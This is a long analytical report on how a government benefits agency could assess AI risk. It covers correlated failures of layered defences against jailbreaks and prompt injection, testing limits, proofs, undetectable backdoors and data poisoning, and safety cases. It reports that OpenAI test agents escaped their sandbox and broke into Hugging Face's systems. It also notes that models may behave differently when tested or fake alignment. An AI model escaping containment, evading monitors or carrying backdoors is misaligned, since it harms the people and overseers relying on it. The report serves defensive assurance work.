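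One retest in which the attack fails is not enough, because a language model may respond differently to the same prompt each time. An attack that still works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing in all of 299 independent attempts. The agency would therefore need to see a single attack fail roughly 300 times in a row to be 95% confident that its success rate had fallen below 1%.

New kinds of attack should also become rarer while testers work as hard as before. If testers keep finding new families of attack at the same rate, they are probably not running out of families to find, however many individual attacks engineers have blocked. A year with few new attacks would mean little if testers had moved to other work or attackers had stopped publishing what they found.

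A design change that stopped a whole class of attacks would be stronger evidence than any number of tests in which no attack succeeded. Parameterised queries did this for SQL injection, but ASIDE has so far only made prompt injection less likely to succeed.

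## Whether layers of defence fail together

No single protection is likely to stop every attack on a language model, so the hypothetical benefits agency would use several. It might filter incoming documents, have a second model check each decision, and apply a set of fixed rules before paying. An attacker would have to get past all three. Security engineers call this layering defence in depth. How much it helps depends on whether attacks that get past one layer tend to get past the others too.

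Defence in depth was originally a military term. An army that holds several lines can lose the first and still stop the enemy at the next. Nuclear engineers apply the same principle when they combine reliable equipment with monitoring, and with emergency plans in case the equipment fails. The psychologist James Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that protection fails, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both adopted defence in depth for AI.

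### What correlation does to the arithmetic

Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so two layers together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. Dung and Mai calculate that ten such layers would all fail together only once in 10 billion times. But if the ten layers always fail on the same occasions, they fail together one time in ten, which is no better than a single layer.

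Real layers usually fall somewhere between these extremes. For two layers that face the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates of the two layers, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. *ρ* is 0 if the failures are unrelated, and 1 if two layers with the same miss rate always miss the same attacks. If both miss rates are 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.43, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.43 × 0.09, or about 0.039. Together the two layers miss about 4.9% of attacks, instead of the 1% they would miss if their failures were unrelated.

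In the earlier example, the agency faced 10,000 attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and lost £200,000. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would give that 1% success rate. If the layers' failures had a correlation of 0.43, about 487 attacks would succeed and the loss would be about £970,000. An official who had accepted the risk based on the £200,000 figure would have underestimated the loss almost fivefold.

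### Why separately built checks miss the same cases

Two checks can fail together even if they were built independently, because some cases are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee modelled this in 1985 for software that separate teams write to the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies their model to AI systems that write, defend and test software. The rate at which both checks miss is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those rates, which measures how much they rise and fall together from one case to the next.

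Suppose a tenth of the doctored letters sent to the benefits agency are excellent forgeries. Each check misses 55% of these and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the checks' errors are otherwise independent, two checks together miss 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or about 3.3%, which is more than three times the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Three such checks miss 1.7%, which is 17 times the predicted 0.1%.

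In 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment that tested whether programs developed separately fail independently. They compared 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. As Ghanem recounts, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Had the failures been independent, running several programs and taking a majority vote would have been an inexpensive way to get very reliable software. Ghanem also cites two preprints from 2026 that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and again found substantial shared failure.

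Layers can also fail from a single cause, such as a corrupted update that one supplier delivers to all of them. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure and often estimate it with a beta factor, the share of a layer's failures whose cause also makes the other layers fail. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the beta factor is 15%, then 1.5% of attacks get past every layer because of the common cause. Independent failures add about 0.7% with two layers and 0.06% with three. Adding a third layer therefore lowers the total from 2.2% to about 1.6%, but more layers of the same kind cannot bring it below 1.5%.

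### Two judges, or one judge and some rules

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) measured five layers meant to stop an AI agent's dangerous actions, such as deleting a working database, before the agent carried them out. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The other four were language models acting as judges. Yang tested the layers on 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block.

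| Layers | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each of the two judges missed 59 dangerous actions, 29 of them the same. This is a correlation of about 0.43, as in the worked example above. The rules and the judge missed only seven actions in common, about as many as expected by chance.

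Yang also converts these results into a number of independent layers:

*n* = ln(*P*) / ln(*g*)

Here *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. By this measure, the two judges together provide 1.3 layers of defence, and the rules with one judge provide about 2.1.

Using judges from different companies made little difference. An OpenAI judge paired with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek counted as 1.26 layers, no better than most pairs from a single company. DeepSeek's judge paired with the rules counted as 1.83 layers.

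A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to what it added. Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges and added either the original rules or the fourth judge. In total, the rules caught 86 of the actions the judges had missed, with some counted more than once, and the fourth judge caught 22. Adding an extra set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

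These results depend partly on what counts as a miss. Judges could refer an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it, and one judge did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if every referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the true rate. Referrals count as catches in the table above but as misses in the figures of 86 and 22.

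The good result for the rules has several limits. No attacker adapted to the layers, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. All three collections of actions came from Yang's own project, whose team had added rules after some of the test actions exposed gaps. The default rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in the collection they were not designed for. When Yang tried a collection from another team, every layer missed most cases, and the rules and judges were only about halfway between failing together and failing independently. Yang therefore concludes only that the main test detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, not that they are independent.

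### Seven safeguards under attack

Engineers who calculate how often a pump and its backup will fail together can assume that nobody is trying to make them fail, but an attacker looks for weaknesses that layers of defence share. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) reported tests of seven safeguards against automated jailbreaks that adapted to each one. The safeguards included filters for unusual text, detectors that read the model's internal state, and a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers.

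They argue that people who discuss whether safeguards "fail together" often confuse three quantities:

- whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker tailors a separate attack to each
- whether two safeguards fail on exactly the same prompt, which is what the correlation formula describes
- how often an attacker succeeds against the whole system with every safeguard in place

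An agency needs to know how often a single letter fools both checks, and can't calculate this from how often each check is fooled separately. For example, two checks might both be vulnerable to claims about an invented back injury, but each might require different wording, so that no single letter fools both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of 100 harmful requests succeeded against each safeguard. Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When the researchers repeatedly attacked the model with no safeguards, the results of separate runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, and the baseline itself varied by 0.094 between runs. The experiment therefore could not distinguish any pair's shared failures from the agreement already present without safeguards.

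Most of that agreement arose because the model readily complied with some harmful requests and not others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation between the safeguards. They still weren't independent, but the researchers could not attribute the remaining correlation to how any two of them work. Pairs that included the guard model had correlations close to zero, mainly because it blocked almost everything and so left few failures to compare.

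The second quantity, the correlation between safeguards, was misleading for a different reason. On 800 prompts given to every safeguard, two of the safeguards had a correlation of 1. Neither had blocked a single prompt, so their results were identical to each other and to the results with no safeguard. A department that measured only the correlation might have wrongly concluded that the two shared a blind spot.

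The safeguards worked less well together than separate tests suggested. With no safeguards, 74% of attacks succeeded. With six safeguards, not including the guard model, 57% succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed had attacked each of the six separately and predicted 47%, the share of requests that succeeded against every one, so the prediction already allowed for shared failures. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so adding the other five reduced the attack success rate by only about 7 percentage points. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

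Adding the guard model reduced the attack success rate to 2%, but the guard model alone had let through only 3% of attacks, a difference too small to be meaningful. Against a second kind of attack, which used about a thirtieth of the search effort, the guard model let through 19%. An agency that tested its strongest layer against one kind of attack could therefore badly misjudge how well that layer would stop another.

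Both models that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked are small and old by the standards of 2026. The figures above come from Vicuna-7B, and the other model was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Attacks on Llama 2 without safeguards succeeded only about 15% of the time, which left too few successes to compare pairs of safeguards. The six safeguards together again did worse than predicted, letting through 6.3% of attacks rather than the predicted 1.3%. The study tested single-message jailbreaks but not prompt injection, so its rates can't be applied to a benefits system running on a current model. They do give an agency good reason to test attacks on its whole system before relying on a figure calculated from tests of the parts.

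### CivicShield's headline figure

CivicShield, Patil's design for protecting government chatbots, has seven layers drawn from fields such as network security, aviation and the study of immune systems. Patil estimates that an attack spread over several messages would get past each of four layers 30% of the time for a filter based on meaning, 15% for a program that tracks the conversation, 20% for a detector of unusual behaviour and 5% for human reviewers. Multiplying these estimates gives 0.045%, or one attack in about 2,200.

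That figure assumes that the layers fail independently. Patil acknowledges that they may not, since the first three all depend on interpreting language, and an attack that sounds like an ordinary conversation might evade them all. The paper therefore includes a table of results for different levels of correlation, along with the formula

*P* = *P*(independent)^(1 − *ρ*) × *P*(worst layer)^*ρ*

The formula does not produce the figures in the table. The right-hand column below applies it with 30% as the worst layer's miss rate.

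| Correlation | Patil's table | Patil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% |

The table's last figure is also impossible given Patil's own estimates. An attack has to get past all four layers, and the human reviewers let through only 5%, so the total cannot exceed 5% however correlated the layers are. The formula's result exceeds this limit too once the correlation is high enough, and reaches 30% when the correlation is 1.

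In either version, the headline figure depends heavily on the layers failing independently. If the benefits agency faced 10,000 attacks a year, it would lose about £9,000 at a success rate of 0.045%, but £700,000 at 3.5%, the rate Patil's table labels "conservative realistic". Patil argues that layers from different fields should have little in common, and puts the beta factor at no more than 15%. That limit is based on the share of attack types in Patil's own list that would work against any method of detection, not on measured failures.

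Patil tested four of the layers in a simulation, but not the human reviewers. The layers caught every attack of two kinds that build up gradually over a conversation, which supports the low estimates for such attacks. However, they missed 27% of all the hostile scenarios and 53% of the harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Patil says the estimates need testing against real failures and proposes measuring how often the layers fail together. Until someone does that, a department should not use the 0.045% estimate in a risk assessment.

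### What a correlated layer is still worth

None of this means that an agency should rely on a single layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. It lowers the attack success rate by

*p*₁ × (1 − the share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses)

In the example with a correlation of 0.43, the second layer misses about 49% of what the first misses, so it cuts the success rate from 10% to 4.9%. For the benefits agency, that prevents about 513 false awards a year, worth just over £1 million. The correlation makes the second layer much less valuable than it would be if the two layers failed independently, but it may still save much more than it costs.

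Whether the layer saves money overall depends on how many honest claims it stops. If it wrongly sends 1% of the 990,000 honest claims to a caseworker, who spends half an hour on each at £25 an hour, the extra work costs about £124,000. If it sends 10%, the work costs about £1.24 million, which is more than the layer saves.

False alarms can build up faster than separate tests suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their system 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The unprotected Vicuna model refused 8 of them. When the researchers tested the seven safeguards separately, at least one caused a refusal on 60 of the requests. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 for which no safeguard had caused a refusal on its own. On another set of 400 harmless requests, it refused all but two. These requests were harder to classify than ordinary ones, so the rate for real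 claimants would probably be lower. Even so, an agency that kept adding layers could end up refusing almost all legitimate claims along with the fraudulent ones.

An average miss rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attack that can be reused. Extra layers help against such an attack mainly by making it harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak tests suggest that layers can have this effect, although nobody knows how closely the layers' failures were correlated.

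### What makes layers differ in kind

Standards for checking software usually treat a checker as independent if it belongs to a separate organisation. Ghanem cites one, IEEE 1012, that requires technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Two companies can meet that standard and still license the same AI model, or use models trained on much the same public text. If the benefits agency's contract requires "two independent suppliers", the agency might still get two systems with the same weaknesses.

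Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may share: training data, the model they descend from, training methods and vendor, surrounding tools and instructions, method of checking, and what they check against. Changing the vendor also changes the training methods and perhaps part of the model ancestry, but it usually leaves much of the training data the same. This fits Yang's finding that judges from different companies missed many of the same actions.

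Some of a system's protections come from how its model was trained. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as intended, and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. Three of the cheapest techniques train a model on ratings from people, ratings from another AI system, or guidance from a weaker supervisor. The same five conditions could make all three fail, including a model learning to fake good behaviour during training. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model that behaves well in training behaves differently in new situations. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about failures instead of measuring them, and they were concerned with catastrophe from far more capable systems, not benefit fraud. Still, if the agency's main model and its second model both learned from human ratings, the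 agency can't assume that their training gives it two independent protections.

Changing the method of checking makes a bigger difference. Fixed rules or a mathematical proof need not share a language model's blind spots, at least for the faults they cover. Examples include Yang's rules and a spending cap enforced by ordinary software. But such checks are often narrow. A cap can't detect a false letter, and rules written for one type of attack may miss most attacks of another type.

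Having layers check against different evidence can also help. If the agency's model and a second model both read the same doctored payslip, they may well make the same mistake, because both rely on a document that the attacker controls. A program that looks up what the employer reported to the tax office uses evidence that the claimant didn't supply, so the attacker would also have to corrupt the tax record or find an employer willing to lie. All three checks would still fail together if the agency had given them the wrong income limit.

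An agency can test whether two layers of defence fail independently. Ghanem proposes a ratio that compares how often two AI systems fail together with how often they would if their failures were independent. A ratio of 1 is consistent with independence, and a higher one means that the failures are correlated. The same calculation gives about 4.7 for Yang's two judges and about 0.9 for the rules and one judge. The benefits agency could have a red team write several hundred false claims, run them through both layers and calculate the ratio for each type of attack. It would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier changed a model. In Yang's study, a different model from the one requested handled 50 of one judge's 112 batches, and in 36 of those batches the only sign of the change was a field recording which model had answered.

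The agency can most easily build different kinds of layers where it can compare a claim with a separate record, as it can for age, identity and income. No such record shows whether back pain prevents someone from working. A second model would read the same medical letter, and a rule could do little more than check that the letter exists and comes from a registered doctor. An examination by the agency's own doctor would provide new evidence, but the system saves only £12.50 a claim, so the agency could afford to examine only a small share of claimants.

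## What testing, proof and assurance cases can establish

The official who signs off on the benefits agency's remaining risk needs evidence that the whole system is secure enough. The agency can test the system, prove facts about its code, or inspect the model and its suppliers. It can then combine the results in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use.

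### How much a clean test is worth

Suppose the agency picks *n* past claims at random, runs them through the system, and has staff check the answers. All of them are right. The true error rate may still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the claims that the system gets wrong. If the error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent claims all come out right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time, set

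(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After *n* trials without an error, the agency can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million error-free trials, and a single error among them would raise it to about 1.6 in a million.

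Running the software on three million claims would be cheap, but people would have to re-decide those claims to establish the right answers. At £100 a claim, that would cost £300 million, which is 24 times the £12.5 million the system saves each year. The agency could instead compare the system's answers with caseworkers' past decisions and re-decide only the claims where they differ. If they differed on 1% of claims, that would cost £3 million, but the comparison would miss every claim that the caseworker and the system got wrong in the same way.

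The agency doesn't need such a low error rate for honest claims. If one claim in a thousand led to a wrong award, the cost would be only £2 million a year, and 3,000 trials without a wrong award, costing £300,000, are enough to rule out a higher error rate. Ordinary testing works well for a question like this, but much less well when a single failure could kill hundreds of people.

### Reliability too high to measure

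Engineers have known about this limit since the early 1990s, when computers were taking over the flight controls of airliners. Two papers set out the problem in 1993. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years to see it fail. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

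Fixing bugs and projecting the improvement forward can still require an impractical amount of testing to reach a reliability target. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers had removed the first bug, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

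Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long run without failures should lead someone to believe. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the software, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To have an even chance of lasting a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing.

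An observer with good reason to trust the software beforehand could conclude more, so much of the argument depends on where that trust could come from. One possible source is the supplier's record. By a similar calculation, if a supplier's first ten products all met the target, the chance that the eleventh will miss it is one in twelve. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long clean test helps, but not nearly enough to reach one in a billion.

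Systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing it to the airliner standard would take about 1.3 years. However, they also pointed out that testers must determine whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than running the program. A benefits system doesn't qualify, even though nobody needs its decisions within milliseconds, because the agency takes four hours to check each answer.

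Regulators have let people use such software anyway. *Design for validation* recounts that the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe two ways regulators have dealt with this problem. Aviation guidelines dropped numerical targets for software errors and relied on good engineering practice, which Littlewood and Strigini think falls far short of the assurance needed. British nuclear guidance assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was called on, however good it seemed, so a plant that needed better had to have other protection as well. The nuclear approach suits AI better because it doesn't rely on software being more reliable than anyone can measure.

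### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The 3/*n* rule depends on the test claims being a fair sample of the claims the system will receive. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that all such figures describe a program's reliability only in a particular environment, so users in different places may find the same program good or bad. An attacker can change the environment without altering the software.

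Suppose one in ten billion of the letters claimants might ordinarily write would make the model approve any claim. A random test sample of three million letters would have about a 0.03% chance of including one. The test would almost certainly find no such letter, and the agency could correctly conclude that honest claimants will hardly ever write one. But an attacker who finds one can send it 50,000 times and succeed every time.

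Red teams try to find successful prompt injections before attackers do, but their results are easy to misread. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers given ten tries succeeded with prompt injection about half the time, according to figures from developers of models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If the tries were independent, each would have had about a 7% chance of success. An agency that gave its testers one try per attack might report that the system blocked 93% of attacks, even though an attacker with ten tries would get through about half the time, and one who adapted after each failure may do even better.

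A red team that finds a weakness also gives the agency a rough measure of the effort needed to find it. If the team finds nothing, the agency knows only that these testers failed with the time and access they had. The agency can't use that result to calculate the probability that an attack will succeed, because the testers' attempts were not a random sample of the attacks that criminals will try. The testers' effort is still a rough guide to how much work an attack would take people of similar skill.

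Tests may not match real use even without an attacker. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI (2026) reported that employees using a model built for long tasks saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on those tests also made the model behave more safely in use.

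A system's clean record does not carry over to an updated version because, as Littlewood and Strigini warn, a bad repair can make software worse by any amount. If the agency's supplier replaces the model every three months, each version will decide about 250,000 claims. Even if staff checked every decision and found no errors, the bound for honest claims would never fall below 12 in a million.

### What a proof covers

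A proof can cover every possible input, including those an attacker chooses, so it doesn't depend on a fair sample. The best-known example in security is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may read and change. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues described a version with 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of low-level assembler code, and proved that the C code does what its specification requires. The theorems about perfect gatekeepers did not rule this out, because the team had only one program to judge.

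According to the seL4 project, later proofs extended the result to show that, in some configurations, one program can't change another's data, learn its secrets or interfere with its access to resources without authorisation. The project has found no functional defects in the verified code since completing the first proof in 2009, but in that time it has found small defects in every class of code the proofs don't cover. Although this is the project's own account, the comparison is useful because the same people wrote and used both kinds of code.

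seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions on which the proofs rest. The hardware must work as the engineers' model predicts and must not have been tampered with. About 340 lines of assembler on one common type of processor must be correct, as must about 1,200 lines of code that start the system. Devices that write directly to memory must behave properly or have verified software controlling them. The proof of secrecy leaves out timing, so a program might still obtain information from how long an operation takes.

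The benefits agency could use such a kernel to isolate the model from the program that makes payments. Provided the assumptions held, even an attacker in full control of the model could not alter the payment program. An administrator who gave the model write access to that program would remove this protection, but the proof would still be valid because it covers only correctly configured systems. The kernel would also pass the model's "eligible" result to the payment program even if a doctored letter had caused it.

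Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proof might one day give almost complete assurance about small, well-understood problems, but that there were no such problems yet. The seL4 kernel is a good candidate for the first. Spending caps and identity checks might be others, since an engineer can state exactly what each must do. For example, an agency could try to prove that daily payments never exceed £6 million, or that the system never pays a claim before confirming the claimant's identity.

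### Why "decides fairly" is hard to prove

A mathematician can't prove that a system decides fairly until someone defines "fairly" in mathematical terms, and reasonable definitions conflict. For example, suppose 500 of the 1,000 claimants in one group are eligible, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. If the system approves 90% of eligible people and 10% of ineligible people in both groups, it treats the groups alike by one definition.

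The system makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but a larger share of its awards is wrong in the second. In the first group it makes 450 correct awards and 50 wrong ones, so 10% are wrong. In the second it makes 180 correct awards and 80 wrong ones, so 31% are wrong. An investigator who checked awards would therefore have good reason to suspect the second group more. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that an imperfect system can't equalise all these rates when the groups differ in the share of people who qualify. Someone has to make a political decision about which rates matter most.

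Even with an agreed definition, every rate in the example depends on knowing who is eligible, and officials may disagree about that when a claim calls for judgement. Error rates also depend on who applies, so an attacker could change them by submitting thousands of false claims, without changing the system.

### Inspecting the model

An agency might inspect the inside of a system for signs of tampering instead of testing it from outside. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why such an inspection can fail even with ordinary software. His example was a compiler, which translates the source code people write into code a computer can run.

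An attacker could alter a compiler so that it adds a hidden way in whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this alteration, so the attacker makes a second one, which adds both alterations whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself. The attacker can then restore the original source code. Every later version of the compiler will still contain both alterations, but nobody can find them by reading the source code of the compiler or the password program.

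Engineers can partly guard against a compromised compiler. David A. Wheeler developed a check that rebuilds the compiler from its source code, using a second compiler from an unrelated supplier, and compares the result with the original. The seL4 project uses automatic tools to verify that the compiled kernel matches its C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler in the configurations those tools support. Both remedies work because the source code states exactly what the program should do, but a language model has no equivalent. Engineers can read the billions of numbers inside a model, but they can't work out from them everything it will do.

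A small number of malicious documents may be enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. Bengio and colleagues report research in which 250 such documents in the training data made a model misbehave when it later received particular prompts, regardless of the model's size.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues went further in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor here is a hidden change that lets whoever planted it control the model's answers. They call a backdoor undetectable if no practical procedure can distinguish the altered model from an honest one noticeably better than guessing. They proved two main results, which differ in what the inspector can see:

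- If the inspector can only send inputs and read answers, an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor in any model. The altered model behaves normally unless an input contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. The proof assumes that such signatures are secure, as much of online commerce already does.
- If the inspector can also see all the model's numbers and its training data, an attacker can still hide a backdoor in certain simple models that combine randomly chosen features. The attacker only has to tamper with the random choices. This proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem is too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

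Under the first result, even three billion clean trials would reveal nothing. The second doesn't cover the large language models that agencies buy, so an inspector who could examine those might find something. Both results require an attacker who controls the training or can alter the finished model. The results are therefore a serious concern if a hostile state might have infiltrated the supplier, but much less so if the attacker is a claimant with a doctored letter.

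An agency may be able to get rid of a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed how in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Suppose a model's only task is to calculate deductions from an award, and the correct deduction is always 50p for each pound of income. For an income of £1,400, the agency splits the income at random, say into £523 and £877, and asks the model for the deduction on each part separately. The answers, £261.50 and £438.50, add up to the correct deduction of £700. The model never receives the figure £1,400, so a backdoor that responds only to that figure isn't triggered. Repeating this with other random splits and taking the most common total protects against occasional wrong answers.

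The method works however well the backdoor is hidden, but only when the right answers follow one of a few known mathematical patterns. Nobody knows how to split a medical letter into two random letters whose answers add up to the right decision. For a model that reads letters, an inspection can establish more about its origin than about its behaviour. A developer's digital signature shows that nobody has altered the model since the developer signed it, but it is no evidence that the developer or the training data was trustworthy.

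### An assurance case for the benefits system

No single piece of this evidence is enough, so the agency has to combine it. An assurance case starts with a claim about the system in a particular use, then sets out the argument for it and the evidence for each step. A good one also records any doubts about them. For the benefits system, the main claim might be that attacks will cost no more than £2.5 million a year.

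The argument is that routine attacks will obtain at most 100 awards, worth £200,000 in total, and that at most two reusable attacks will each obtain 500 awards, together worth £1 million per attack, before staff stop them. The total is therefore at most £2.2 million. The argument depends on four supporting claims, and the evidence given for them here is invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
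|---|---|---|
| The model cannot release money itself | Engineers reviewed the access rules and tested the barrier | They may have overlooked a connection |
| Routine attacks win at most 100 awards a year | The agency expects 10,000 attempts, and 0.8% of a red team's attempts succeeded | Real attackers may be more skilled or more persistent |
| Staff stop a reusable attack within 500 false awards | They did so in all ten drills | Ten drills are few, and staff may have expected them |
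| Attackers find at most two reusable attacks a year | Staff discovered one last year | Staff may have missed others, and attackers keep looking |

Ten successful drills out of ten are weak evidence that staff can reliably meet the limit. If they missed it 26% of the time, they would still pass ten drills in a row about one time in twenty. The agency would need 59 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that staff miss the limit less than 5% of the time. It can run more drills, and random audits of real decisions would provide further evidence.

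The claim about the number of reusable attacks is the weakest, because no test can establish how many methods attackers will discover next year. A third attack would bring the cost to £3.2 million. The agency could replace this prediction with a rule that the system stops making awards automatically after the second reusable attack. The claim would then depend on whether the agency follows the rule and has kept enough caseworkers to take over, both of which it has some control over.

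An error in the first claim would do the most damage, because the rest of the argument assumes that an attacker must win awards one at a time. If the model could reach the payment system, an attacker might take the whole daily cap of £6 million at once, or more if the same barrier protected the cap. Littlewood and Strigini recommend estimating the chance that such an assumption holds and, to be cautious, assuming that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. If the engineers are 95% sure of the barrier, the official should be no more than 95% sure of the main claim, however good the other evidence is. Doubts can also add up. If each of the four supporting claims has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 40%.

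In July 2026, OpenAI test agents escaped their sandbox, a closed software environment meant to isolate them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Business Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). An assurance case that assumed the agents were isolated would have rested on a false assumption. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

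### Safety cases for frontier AI

Aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have long used safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal does not extend to companies that build products on those models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an argument about deployment "in a given context". The benefits agency would therefore learn little about medical letters and false awards from a developer's case for a general model, and would have to write its own case.

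OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings unprecedented complexity.

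OpenAI's training guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under them, developers should keep unalterable records of what agents do, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. A test is poor evidence of how a model will behave in use if the model behaves differently when tested. Several senior managers should review each case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The guidelines do not cover deployment, so they would not help a government decide whether to use a model.

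OpenAI has since said it has introduced safety cases. It also offers some evidence that its monitoring works. Business Today reports that when the company replayed records of the July incident through its new system, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI designed the system after the incident, and replaying a known attack can't show how well the system would detect a new one. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research then found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

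Critics disagree about how much the cases are worth. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was not sure OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would improve greatly on current practice. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety at the University of York, call the debate over frontier safety cases "nascent" and want to rethink its foundations.

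Older industries have also learned that people can write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the case had missed key dangers, partly because the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. An agency that has already announced its new benefits system and budgeted for the savings would be under similar pressure to conclude that the system is safe. It could resist some of that pressure by paying a separate team to look for flaws in the case, and by giving both the case and the team's findings to the official who signs for the risk.

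## Whether human officials and human reviewers are safer

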